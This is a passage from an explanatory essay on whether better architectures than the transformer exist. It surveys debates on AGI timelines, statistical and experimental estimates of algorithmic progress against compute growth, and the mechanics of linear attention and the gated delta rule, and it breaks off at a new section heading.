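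This suggests that designs about as good as the transformer are common, but it doesn't show that better ones are easy to find. The commenter is still "quite certain that hugely superior architectures exist", with both better constants and better exponents. A better constant saves the same factor of compute at every scale, while a better exponent saves more as models get larger. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, each halving of the removable loss takes about fifty times the compute, which corresponds to an exponent of roughly 0.18. With an exponent of 0.25, each halving would take 16 times the compute, so three halvings would take about 4,000 times instead of 125,000. An architecture like that would be worth a very long search, but the resemblance among known designs doesn't indicate where to find it.

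François Chollet, who created the ARC tests of reasoning, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same resemblance. In a remark relayed in a 2024 Hacker News thread, *Were RNNs all we needed?*, he took the number of recent designs that roughly match transformers as proof that architecture isn't fundamentally important in deep learning, which he regards as fitting curves to data. He argued that the critical factor is the dataset. If he is right, researchers could fully explore the known kinds of network and find many that work about as well as the transformer but none that is clearly better.

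The old LSTM's trouble with later tokens shows that the premise has limits, too. If closely related architectures can differ that much in what they gain from more compute, researchers shouldn't assume they have exhausted a family after testing a few of its members.

### What evolution's success implies

Evolution has already produced one workable design for general intelligence. TsviBT (2023) granted in passing, in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, that AGI must therefore be feasible, and a reader, Max H, replied that this concession was itself a reason to expect AGI soon. Max H argued that evolution is an "extremely dumb" optimiser that works by mutation and selection, under biological constraints that engineers don't face, yet it overcame every obstacle on the way to human intelligence. Max H concluded that the number of hard, independent obstacles must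 be limited, and that language models show people can overcome some of them with much less than a planet's worth of trial and error.

A bolder form of the argument holds that there are many workable designs for intelligence. Evolution keeps whatever is good enough, even if it isn't the best, so the brain should be a fairly arbitrary pick from these designs, most of which never evolved. Similarly, a camera forms images without being built like an eye. Engineers who search deliberately should find other designs that work.

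Max H's version gives only a very loose upper bound on the difficulty, since evolution ran across a whole planet for hundreds of millions of years. The bolder form is weaker than it looks, because we can't tell from a single example how many others there are. There is also a selection effect, because only creatures whose evolution produced intelligence can ask how hard it was. They would find a success in their past even if such successes were extraordinarily rare.

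In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 written debate with the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski, TsviBT also argues that evolution's search was very rich, since it varied minds along many algorithmic dimensions and had a great deal of time to build one change on another. Its feedback was also rich, because a genome succeeded or failed according to the mind that grew from it over long stretches of sensing, moving and playing with ideas. Machine-learning researchers, by contrast, usually judge a new architecture by its loss on a body of text or its score on a set of benchmarks.

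The two descriptions are compatible. Evolution proposed changes at random but tested them thoroughly, while researchers propose changes far more cleverly but test them more narrowly. Evolution's success therefore carries over to AI only if clever proposals make up for narrow tests, and neither Max H nor TsviBT has a measurement that would show whether they do.

### How many ideas at once

TsviBT argues that a strong mind requires several algorithmic ideas, that people have found few of them, and that current systems give no strong evidence that most are already in place. Without such evidence, he says, we should no more expect a piece of silicon to contain these ideas than expect a pile of steel to be a bridge. He notes that language models need a lot of data and handle truly new problems badly compared with a person who knew as much. In a separate comment, he lists three things he wouldn't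 expect soon: an AI that invents mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, one that does insightful science on its own, and one that matches the language models of the time with 1/300 of the training data. The first two predictions look less safe now than when he made them, because models have become much stronger at research mathematics. The third bears most directly on whether current systems lack a better way to learn.

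TsviBT uses "architecture" to mean the whole system, including how it learns. A shortage of ideas in his sense may therefore not be a shortage of network designs, and a complete survey of layer types might not reduce it.

How much the shortage matters depends on whether each idea helps by itself. Suppose researchers have 100 candidate ideas and need a particular three. If each of the three improves results alone, 100 tests will find them all. If the benefit appears only when all three are present, there are 161,700 combinations to try, and if five ideas must be present together, there are more than 75 million. TsviBT's position is much stronger if the ideas are useless alone, though it doesn't strictly require that. Evolution is no simple guide here, because it could build only on changes that did no serious harm at the time.

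Demski thinks researchers can deal with obstacles one at a time. Mateusz, who attended a live debate between Demski and TsviBT, had argued TsviBT's side by comparing the question to the debate over AI safety. He said Demski could suggest a fix for each flaw in language models as it came up, but should expect further flaws that nobody had thought of, and that in the safety debate a single such oversight could be fatal. Demski accepted that unknown flaws might exist but denied that they matter in the same way, because researchers who fail to make a system more capable can try again, while those who fail to make a dangerous system safe may not get a second chance. He added that researchers only need to improve AI systems' research skills until those systems can speed up the rest of the work.

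Demski cites two pivots by OpenAI to show that the leading laboratories can change course when a method stops producing gains. OpenAI added training on human judgements with ChatGPT in 2022, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers in 2024. He calls these architectural improvements, but both changed the training and kept the transformer. They show that laboratories can find new methods under pressure, which makes it more plausible that laboratories won't need new architectures, but they don't show that laboratories can find them.

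Demski also cites BabyLM, a challenge to train language models on roughly as much text as a person encounters. With some architectural tweaks and repeated passes over the same text, entrants reached about the level of GPT-2. He takes this as a sign that deep learning doesn't inherently need so much data. TsviBT answers that GPT-2's level is far below that of current models or of people. Both are right about the result, which shows that modest changes can improve data efficiency considerably but leaves open whether more changes of the same sort would close the gap.

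TsviBT replies that AI assistance speeds up the wrong parts of research. He argues that most researchers never have the kind of idea he has in mind, and a few exceptional ones have several, each after long struggle, so ten times as much free time wouldn't produce such ideas ten times as fast. He doubts that automation would more than double the pace. In terms of the search formula, Demski is counting on a large $n$, but unlimited retries are a strong argument only if the right design is among those people try. TsviBT argues that $p$ is close to zero for the designs laboratories are trying.

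Some commenters on the 2023 essay took a more moderate position. Nick Tarleton doubted that many ideas must be missing, since a clever architecture for continuous training might be enough and might need little new theory. Vladimir Nesov suggested that when a simple, revealing experiment can be put together from available parts, experts will often find it by intuition. Once people have tried many experiments and no new parts have appeared for some time, more tinkering is less likely to work, and further progress requires deeper understanding. Nesov thought that scaling had recently supplied many new parts, so tinkering was far from exhausted. This is a better definition of exhaustion than a count of designs because it can be observed. A year or two without a significant breakthrough would suggest that the current stock of parts was running out, though one new part could replenish it.

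### Jumps and small steps

The strength of Demski's case depends on researchers learning where to go next from failures and partial successes. Thane Ruthenis, whose essay *A Bear Case* (2025) predicts that today's approach to AI will level off, gives a reason to doubt that they can. In the discussion of the essay, he distinguishes continuous from discrete search. A continuous search needs a common material in which small changes can turn anything into anything else, and each stage must be useful in itself. Evolution has this in the genome, and training has it in a network's weights. He argues that inventors have nothing comparable. They didn't reach the aeroplane by gradually altering carriages, or the nuclear bomb by tinkering with TNT, and researchers didn't get from fully connected networks to transformers that way either.

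The last example is open to challenge. Recurrent networks, the LSTM, residual connections, and attention itself all came between the two, and translation systems were using attention about three years before the transformer. *You could have invented Transformers* reconstructs the earlier part of this history as a series of repairs, each suggested by a weakness in the previous method. A program that predicts words by counting phrases does badly when a phrase is rare, even if it has often seen a similar one. Giving each word a list of numbers, with similar lists for words like "king" and "queen", lets the program apply what it learned from "the queen spoke" to "the king spoke". The next steps are to have a neural network predict words from these lists, and then to learn the lists as part of the same training. But a reconstruction made in hindsight leaves out the dead ends, and people at the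 time had to choose among many possible repairs without knowing which would lead to progress.

Small improvements can also add up without following a single path. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, entrants cut the time by a factor of 15 with 21 separate innovations, an average speedup of about 14 per cent each. The innovations touched nearly every part of the system, from the attention layers to the number format. Each could be justified by its own gain, which makes this kind of search easy. But they all reduced the time needed to reach a fixed level of performance, and none had to give the model a new ability.

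Ruthenis replied that the best technology for a job often gives way to one from a different lineage. Cars owed little to horse-breeding, and refrigerators didn't develop from cold cellars. He likewise expects AGI to come from a line of research that is now out of favour. He withdrew the claim that no continuous space of inventions exists, conceding that the ideas people can conceive might form one. By then the two sides had more or less agreed that a change of lineage needn't cause a jump in performance, since cars were only a little better than horses in 1910. Ruthenis guesses that this is because a new approach starts out promising in theory but poor in practice, and people adopt it once it's slightly better than the old one. A footnote in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* adds that iteration tends to smooth out even large breakthroughs, as people work out how best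 to use them.

So we can't conclude from a smooth record of progress that the next architecture will be a modified transformer. Ruthenis's guess also raises a problem for a quick search. If successors spend their early years losing to the technology they will replace, a search that drops every design that loses to a tuned transformer will drop the successor too. None of this means that the space of architectures is large. There may be only a few discrete jumps, and Ruthenis allows that the decisive change could be a slight tweak to the language-model architecture.

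### The hardware lottery

Some designs lose for reasons that have little to do with their merits. In a 2020 essay, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker introduced the term "hardware lottery" for when an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it's better than the alternatives. The LSTM lost partly because graphics processors couldn't run its steps in parallel.

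The handicap can make a more efficient architecture slower to train. If a new architecture needs half as many operations as a transformer to reach the same ability, but runs at 10 per cent of a chip's top speed while the transformer runs at 50 per cent, it takes two and a half times as long to train. Its inventors will have trouble getting the machines for a large run, and without a large run nobody will write the specialised software that might make it run faster. Meanwhile, chip designers optimise for the transformer because that's what their customers train.

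The hardware lottery partly supports and partly weakens the claim that the space of architectures is limited. It shrinks the set of designs that people seriously test, so they may well finish testing that set within a decade. But the set would contain only designs that run well on the chips of the 2020s, and there's no reason to think the best architecture for learning must be one of them.

Researchers can sometimes adapt a design to the chips. For example, designers of newer recurrent layers removed the LSTM's dependence on its previous output so that the layers could train in parallel. This worked because the layers remained useful without that dependence. But if an architecture's advantage came from a long chain of dependent steps, removing the chain would remove the advantage, and its inventors would need different chips or have to run slow experiments.

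## Historical estimates: compute against better algorithms

Comparing published models is one way to check how much of past progress came from scale. If a newer model beats an older one that took the same compute to train, something other than compute must have improved. For example, Ho compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025. Both took about the same compute to train, but the newer one does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Based on how MMLU scores rise with compute, Ho estimates that efficiency improved by a factor of two to five a year. Statistical studies make this kind of comparison across hundreds of models.

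### How a time trend becomes an estimate

The best-known attempt is a 2024 study of language models by Epoch AI and researchers at MIT. They gathered more than 400 models, mostly from papers, and kept the 231 whose parameter count, number of training tokens, publication date and loss on a standard text they knew. The texts were Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, which researchers had used as tests for many years, so old and new models had scores on the same material. Just under half the models were transformers, and most of the rest were recurrent networks such as the LSTM.

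The researchers took the formula for the loss from Hoffmann and colleagues and let each term shrink with time. Their preferred version leaves out the constant floor $E$:

$$L=\frac{A}{P^{a}}\,e^{-a'(Y-Y_0)}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}\,e^{-b'(Y-Y_0)}.$$

Here $Y$ is the year of publication and $Y_0$ is a reference year. The constants $a'$ and $b'$ set how much the loss falls each year for a model whose size and data stay the same. To reach the same loss, a model published a year later needs fewer tokens by a factor of $e^{b'/b}$ and fewer parameters by a factor of $e^{a'/a}$. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two reductions multiply. If the parameters and the tokens needed for a given loss each halved every 16 months, the compute would halve every 8 months.

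The actual result is close to that. The conference version of Epoch AI's study gives a halving time of 7.5 months across a range of statistical models, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months. The central figure means efficiency tripled each year, but the interval allows a yearly gain of anywhere from 1.4 to about 130 times. The researchers call this trend algorithmic progress. It includes everything besides size and data that improved over the years, because the formula has terms only for size, data and date.

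The much-quoted gain of about 22,000 times comes from extending the trend from 2014 to 2023. The researchers call this a naive extrapolation, and no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000 times. Observing a gain that large directly would have required training a 2014 design with a budget that nobody had in 2014.

### The shares in logarithms

Greater efficiency and greater compute multiply each other, so their logarithms add up and can serve as shares. A factor of 22,000 is $10^{4.34}$. Epoch AI's researchers put the growth in compute over the same years at about a million, or $10^{6}$. Together these make $10^{10.34}$, and compute supplies 6 of the 10.34 orders of magnitude, or 58 per cent. The study says "slightly under two-thirds", which is a little generous to compute on its own round numbers. (The million is generous too. At the study's rate of one doubling every six months,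 compute grows 260,000-fold in nine years and takes ten to reach a million.)

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites the 22,000 figure for 2012 to 2023 and compares it with seven orders of magnitude of compute, which puts compute's share at 62 per cent. The last two rows of the table show what two readings of a criticism by the economist Parker Whitfill would imply.

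| Assumption | Gain in efficiency | Growth in compute | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's figures, 2014–2023 | 22,000 | $10^6$ | 58% |
| The figures in Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 22,000 | $10^7$ | 62% |
| Total gain in efficiency cut tenfold | 2,200 | $10^6$ | 64% |
| Yearly growth rate of efficiency cut ninefold | 3 | $10^6$ | 93% |

Epoch AI's researchers also took pairs of models and calculated how much of the predicted improvement came from more parameters, more data and better efficiency. The answer depends on the order in which the changes are made, so they averaged over all possible orders, a method from game theory known as Shapley values. By this method, compute accounts for 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement and algorithms for 5 to 40 per cent.

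The range is wide mainly because the pairs come from different periods. Algorithms account for about 41 per cent of the gain from a recurrent network of 2012 to an LSTM of 2016, but only 7 per cent of the gain from an early transformer of 2018 to GPT-3. The fitted rate of algorithmic progress is the same throughout, but compute's share was larger in the later period because developers were expanding it much faster. A claim that scale was "the main driver" should therefore specify the period, and it holds best for the years just after the transformer appeared.

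### Whitfill's criticism

The fit assumes that all developers are equally efficient in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that they aren't, and that a developer's efficiency may influence how much data and compute it uses. If companies with excellent data engineering also have the largest datasets, the fit attributes part of the engineering's effect to dataset size and understates progress in methods. The fit overstates progress if companies whose methods already put them ahead see no need to scale up. In Whitfill's simulations, where the true improvement was 45 per cent a year, the estimate was 16.5 per cent when the correlation between efficiency and data was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5.

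Gundlach and colleagues say the criticism may reduce the estimate by about an order of magnitude. Applied to the total, that would leave a gain of 2,200 times and barely change the shares. Whitfill's proposal is more drastic. The exponent for data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, where the methods stay fixed, but about 0.04 in Epoch AI's fit. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly term divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. Tripling each year is a growth rate of 1.1 in natural logarithms. A ninth of that is 0.12, or 13 per cent a year, which would make efficiency only three times better after nine years.

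Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and it probably goes too far. The 0.37 comes from a formula with a floor, while the 0.04 comes from one without. A formula without a floor has to treat the curve's flattening as slow progress, which makes its exponents smaller. The yearly term shrinks for the same reason, so much of the effect cancels out in the division. Epoch AI's researchers report that including the floor made no practical difference to their halving times. The general objection still stands, and Ho, a joint first author of the 2024 study, calls it potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

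### Newer estimates

Loss on Wikipedia articles is a poor measure of current models, and models reach the top scores on most benchmarks within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, chosen to best reproduce 1,324 known scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. Two models that never took the same test can be compared through other models that share tests with each of them. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as its Capabilities Index.

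To separate compute from efficiency, the researchers needed to know what compute buys by itself. They found out from three families of Llama models, made by Meta, in which every member of a family has the same training recipe. On average, capability rose by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, or 0.39 for ten times the compute. At the frontier, capability rose by 0.297 a year more than the growth in compute could explain. To get that much from compute alone, a developer would need

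$$e^{0.297/0.168}\approx 6$$

times as much of it each year. The weak point is the 0.168, which comes from only 12 models. The oldest Llama family implies a gain of 5 times a year and the newest implies 20, and with the statistical uncertainty the range runs from 1 to 50. At the lower end there would be no progress in efficiency at all.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, reaches a much higher figure by a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For a given score on a combined index of ten benchmarks, the post finds the first model to reach it and each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before, then draws a line through them. Across these lines, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year at the median and about 60-fold on a weighted average. The post's best guess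 is 20-fold, with a range of 2 to 200.

A single model can change these lines a lot. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach a score of 45. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute, though MIRI acknowledges that nobody discovered a tenfold efficiency gain in that week. The line for this score shows the compute needed falling 30,000-fold a year. After a critic objected, a rerun without Grok 3 and one other large model lowered the weighted average to 44 but left the median at 16, so the median is the better figure to use.

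| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Loss on standard texts, pretraining only | 3 | 1.4–130 |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability at the frontier, distilled models left out | 6 | 1–50 |
| MIRI | Least compute needed to repeat a score | 16–60 | 2–200 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI measures how fast others can catch up with a result already achieved. Catching up is easier than leading, since an existing model can write training data for a smaller one (distillation) and everyone knows the goal is achievable. Estimates for the frontier measure how much further better methods would take a developer whose compute stayed the same. The newer figures also include some gains from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, which the 2024 study excluded. They rely on benchmarks that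 later developers knew about and could train for, which exaggerates the gain. They also count only training compute, so a model that reasons at length before it answers appears to need less compute than it does.

The estimate also depends on the choice of target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that early models can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little. If the target is hard, the early models might have needed unlimited compute to reach it, and algorithms seem to account for nearly everything.

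In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) estimate the effects of both compute and better methods using 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025. They relate the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to training compute, release period and developer. Shared progress in methods was worth a factor of 7.5 over the period, or between three and four times a year. At the frontier, they attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance to compute, because the compute behind the top model grew about 5,000-fold. Below the frontier, better methods mattered more than compute, and the least compute with which a major developer could reach a modest score fell by a factor of 50.

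The result for the frontier depends heavily on an uncertain estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4.5, the top model at the end of the period. OpenAI released it in early 2025 without disclosing its training compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about $4\times10^{27}$ operations. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, even GPT-5 would have needed only $10^{27}$ operations to keep up with the growth in compute across earlier GPT models, and it used less than that. By the regression's coefficients, GPT-4.5 also scored somewhat below what a typical OpenAI model would have reached with the estimated compute, as if it had used only about a quarter as much. An estimate four times too high would be enough to explain the shortfall. The researchers still found that compute mattered most when they repeated the analysis without such estimates,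 so that finding is more reliable than the percentages.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 as a test

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, its final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. GPT-5 still scored higher on the scale that Ho and colleagues constructed, at 2.65 compared with 2.09, which suggests that progress does not depend on ever larger runs. The gap is about as large as a typical year's progress at the frontier, and it opened in about six months. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, a gain of 0.56 at constant compute equals a 28-fold improvement in efficiency.

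Measuring from GPT-4.5 makes GPT-5's gain look larger, though. OpenAI's o1, an earlier reasoning model, was already at 2.28, and o3, also older than GPT-5, was at 2.51. Larger pretraining runs were also still working. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used eight Llama 3 models to predict how much GPT-4.5 should gain from ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, and found that it did at least that well. OpenAI had found that it could get more for its money elsewhere. Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's smaller run to the company's focus on post-training, which includes reinforcement learning.

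We can only roughly estimate how much of the gain came from reasoning. Ho lists an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from about ten times the training compute. If the same held across the whole scale, reasoning would account for 0.39 of the 0.56 gain, or about 70 per cent. Better data and everything else would have to supply the remaining factor of 2.8, and somewhat more to make up for the smaller training run. The 70 per cent includes both reinforcement learning and the extra computing the model does when it answers, and we can't separate the two using public figures. The effect of the extra computing can be large. A commenter on MIRI's post notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 50 on the combined index with reasoning and 41 without it.

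Reasoning models don't fully explain the timing either. Ho and colleagues find that frontier progress nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, some months before the first reasoning models appeared. Their method for detecting such changes gives false alarms in 38 per cent of simulated cases, so the finding may mean little. Ho leans towards better data as the explanation for recent gains made without much growth in training compute.

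Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5, including experiments, than to develop GPT-4.5, since the company's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Statistical studies count only the compute for the final training run, so whatever developers learn from experiments appears in these studies as better algorithms.

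The Capabilities Index has kept rising in 2026, but researchers can't update the split between compute and better algorithms, because the leading laboratories don't publish the training compute of their closed models. They also don't publish how they divide it between pretraining, reinforcement learning and experiments. A study that covered 2026 would have to guess the amount of compute to measure its effect.

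### Architecture within the remainder

These studies count everything except compute as "algorithms", including better data, better optimisers and sometimes training after pretraining. So a high figure for algorithms isn't evidence that architecture matters much, and a new architecture might still help even if the figure were low.

Epoch AI's researchers isolated the effect of one architectural change, the transformer, by adding a term to their formula that marked whether a model was one. They found that transformers needed about 7 times less compute than the alternatives, with an interval of 3 to 46. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a fifth of all the algorithmic gains they estimated, and 8 per cent of the gains from algorithms and compute combined. The researchers didn't control for the length of the test passages, and transformers do better on longer ones. The comparison also leaves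 out the transformer's role in making much larger training runs practical.

Since then, architecture seems to have contributed less. Ho notes that progress of ten times a year would make DeepSeek V3 a million times more efficient than GPT-2, but the two designs don't differ enough to account for that. He thinks most of the difference came from better data, and cites DistilBERT, a small model that learned from a larger one and kept 97 per cent of its abilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. He also suggests that some improvements are worth more at larger scale, and Gundlach and colleagues have experimental evidence for this. In the formula used in the 2024 study, a better method saves the same factor of compute at every scale. If Ho is right, some of the progress the study attributes to a steady stream of discoveries came from a few older ones becoming more valuable as scale increased.

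The shares are also weak evidence about causes. A commenter on the forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most of the innovations would never have happened if computing had stayed expensive, because researchers could not have afforded the necessary trial and error. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) includes this effect in its forecasting model, where investment in compute contributes to progress in algorithms. Millidge's account of bottlenecks implies that the influence also runs from algorithms to compute, so a split of 60 to 40 doesn't mean that developers would have achieved 60 per cent of the progress with compute alone.

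The historical record contains only one change of dominant architecture in language modelling, from recurrent networks to the transformer, so no regression on it can estimate how often such changes occur or how much the next one would help. The 2024 study fits a smooth trend through that change, and its tests for whether progress sped up or slowed down after various years are too weak to show whether the change altered the pace.

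## Controlled experiments that compare architectures

Unlike historical data, an experiment can isolate the effect of an architecture, because researchers can train two networks on the same text and change only the design. They usually report a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the better design cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss. Most of these experiments are small, since few groups can afford to train a large model twice.

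### The LSTM and the transformer

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Epoch AI's study attributed to algorithms. They ran an ablation study on a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, replacing one component at a time with an older one and measuring how much more compute the network then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

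| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Rescaling each token's vector before a block instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A newer optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.67 |
| A newer way of marking the order of tokens (rotary instead of sinusoidal) | 1.44 |
| A newer function inside the feed-forward block (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17 |
| A newer schedule for the learning rate | under 1.05 |

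The gains also overlap. By the separate measurements, a transformer with four of the older components, much like the original of 2017, should have needed 3.55 times as much compute. It needed 1.33 times as much. For the whole step from an LSTM to the modern transformer, multiplying the separate gains predicts a factor of 21.7, but the measured factor is 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting the engine of a Ford Model T into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Anyone who multiplies published improvements together will therefore overestimate total progress. (The combined figures are rough too. When the researchers read them from individual training runs instead of fitted curves, 1.33 becomes 2.7 and 7.9 becomes 5.9.)

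Estimates from other papers for better data, better tokenisers and mixture of experts raise the total to about 76, which still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 290. So the researchers tested whether some inventions give a bigger advantage at larger scale. They trained modern transformers, 2017-style transformers and LSTMs on the same web text, and tuned the learning rate separately for each family. The transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had 1.6 to 20.5 million. The changes to transformers since 2017 gave roughly the same advantage at every size, but the LSTM's disadvantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The researchers estimate that the factor was about 77 at the compute levels of 2017.

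### Why the gap grows

The growth follows from the shape of the curves. Gundlach and colleagues subtracted a floor of 1.9 from every loss and found that the remainder, $\ell$, followed a power law in compute for each family:

$$\ell = A\,C^{-\alpha},\qquad\text{so}\qquad C=\left(\frac{A}{\ell}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer. Dividing the compute that the LSTM needs for a given $\ell$ by the compute that the transformer needs gives

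$$\frac{C_{\text{LSTM}}}{C_{\text{tr}}}=\frac{A_{\text{LSTM}}^{1/0.067}}{A_{\text{tr}}^{1/0.093}}\;\ell^{-(1/0.067\,-\,1/0.093)}=\text{constant}\times\ell^{-4.2}.$$

The ratio rises as the loss falls because the exponents differ. If they were equal, the power of $\ell$ would be zero and the ratio would be the same at every loss. Lowering the loss from 5.3 to 4.4 reduces $\ell$ from 3.4 to 2.5, which multiplies the ratio by $(3.4/2.5)^{4.2}\approx 3.6$, from 7.9 to about 29. Every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute budget nearly doubles its disadvantage.

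The same curves give a 3,360-fold total gain over the LSTM at $1.3\times10^{22}$ operations, the researchers' figure for a notable model of 2023. Replacing the LSTM with a 2017-style transformer accounts for a factor of 352, and adopting Chinchilla's balance between parameters and data accounts for a further factor of 3.7. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6, including a factor of 2 for mixture of experts, a figure the researchers took from other papers. Measured in orders of magnitude, the transformer and the Chinchilla balance together supply 88 per cent of the gain (3.12 of 3.53), and the transformer alone supplies 72 per cent.

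These figures depend on a very long extrapolation. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the largest transformer in the experiment took about $2\times10^{17}$ operations to train. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger. If the true difference between the exponents is up to 25 per cent smaller or larger than measured, and the curves still match the experiment at $10^{16}$ operations, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The researchers calculated the factor of 3.7 from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, not from training runs. They assumed that developers had followed the older advice of Kaplan and colleagues, but for many models nobody knows whether they had.

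The comparison also depends on the choice of LSTM. The transformers got deeper as they got wider, up to 16 layers, while the LSTM had a single layer at every size because the researchers found that a second layer made it worse. But that test is weak evidence about an LSTM thousands of times larger, and the factor of 352 describes a one-layer network of a size they never trained. They also concede that thorough tuning might narrow the gap, because hardly anyone has studied how best to scale an LSTM. In support of their result, they cite earlier work on speech models in which transformers also had the steeper curve. The test passages were also only 128 tokens long, which should have helped the LSTM, since it does worst on later tokens. So there is good evidence that the gap grows with scale, but the estimate of its size at the frontier could be off by a factor of ten.

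The gain needed both the new design and a lot of compute, so the result supports both sides of the debate. A single change of architecture produced most of the gain, while years of refinements to the transformer added little. But the gain from that change is less than eightfold with very little compute, and reaches 352-fold only at $10^{22}$ operations. The result also suggests that if compute stops growing, much of what statistical studies count as algorithmic progress will stop too. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, whose efficiency improves by 63 per cent a year relative to the LSTM but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer of the same date.

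The growing gap also complicates the search for a successor. The two curves cross at around $10^{13}$ operations when extended to smaller compute budgets, so the LSTM would have performed better with a small enough budget. This crossing point is only a rough guide, since the fits begin at $10^{16}$. A laboratory that screens hundreds of designs on small budgets could likewise discard one that would perform best at scale.

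### Linear attention

Most of today's challengers bring back the LSTM's fixed-size memory in a form that trains in parallel. The simplest is linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. The score between the query $q_t$ of token $t$ and the key $k_j$ of each token up to that point then serves directly as the weight of the value $v_j$, and the sum can be rearranged:

$$o_t=\sum_{j\le t} v_j\,(k_j^{T}q_t)=\Big(\sum_{j\le t} v_jk_j^{T}\Big)q_t=S_t\,q_t .$$

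The matrix $S_t$ doesn't depend on the query, so the model doesn't have to keep the earlier keys and values. It keeps only the running total,

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+v_tk_t^{T},$$

which has as many rows as a value has entries and as many columns as a key has entries, however long the text gets. Reading the memory takes one multiplication by the query, so the cost per token stays constant. With softmax in place this rearrangement fails, because the weights depend on the query and the keys jointly.

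However, a running total is a poor memory. Suppose a program sets a variable to 5 and later to 8. Let the variable's key be $(1,0)$ and its value a single number. After the first assignment, the memory is $(5,0)$, and a query for the variable returns 5. After the second, the memory is $(13,0)$, and the query returns 13 instead of 8.

### The gated delta rule

The delta rule fixes this by writing only the difference between the new value and what the memory already holds. The "gated" version, which a layer called Gated DeltaNet uses, also lets old content fade. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) breaks the update down into a prediction, a residual and a correction. For each token, the layer takes these steps:

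1. It multiplies the whole memory by a number $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1, so that old content fades.
2. It looks up the token's key in the faded memory. The result, $\alpha_tS_{t-1}k_t$, is the memory's prediction of the value.
3. It subtracts this prediction from the actual value $v_t$, which leaves the residual.
4. It writes the residual into the memory under the same key, scaled by a number $\beta_t$ that sets how strong the correction is.

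In one line,

$$S_t=\alpha_tS_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(v_t-\alpha_tS_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{T}.$$

In the example, with no fading and a full correction ($\alpha=\beta=1$), the memory predicts 5, the residual is 3, and the stored value becomes 8, the correct value. With $\beta=0.5$ it would become 6.5. If $\alpha$ were 0.9 at every step, an entry that was never refreshed would shrink to about 0.5% of its original size after 50 tokens. The network computes $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ from the current token, so it can learn what to overwrite and when to forget. Kimi Delta Attention, a refinement by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a separate fading rate for each entry of the key, so one part of the memory can fade while another stays intact.

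The delta rule makes it easier to replace a stored item with a better one, which the old LSTM had trouble doing. It also avoids the LSTM's slow step-by-step training, because the update is linear in $S$, and $\alpha_t$, $\beta_t$, the key and the value all come from the current token, not from the previous output. Software can therefore combine the updates for a block of tokens into a few large matrix multiplications and pass only the memory at the end of each block to the next.

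### What a fixed memory loses

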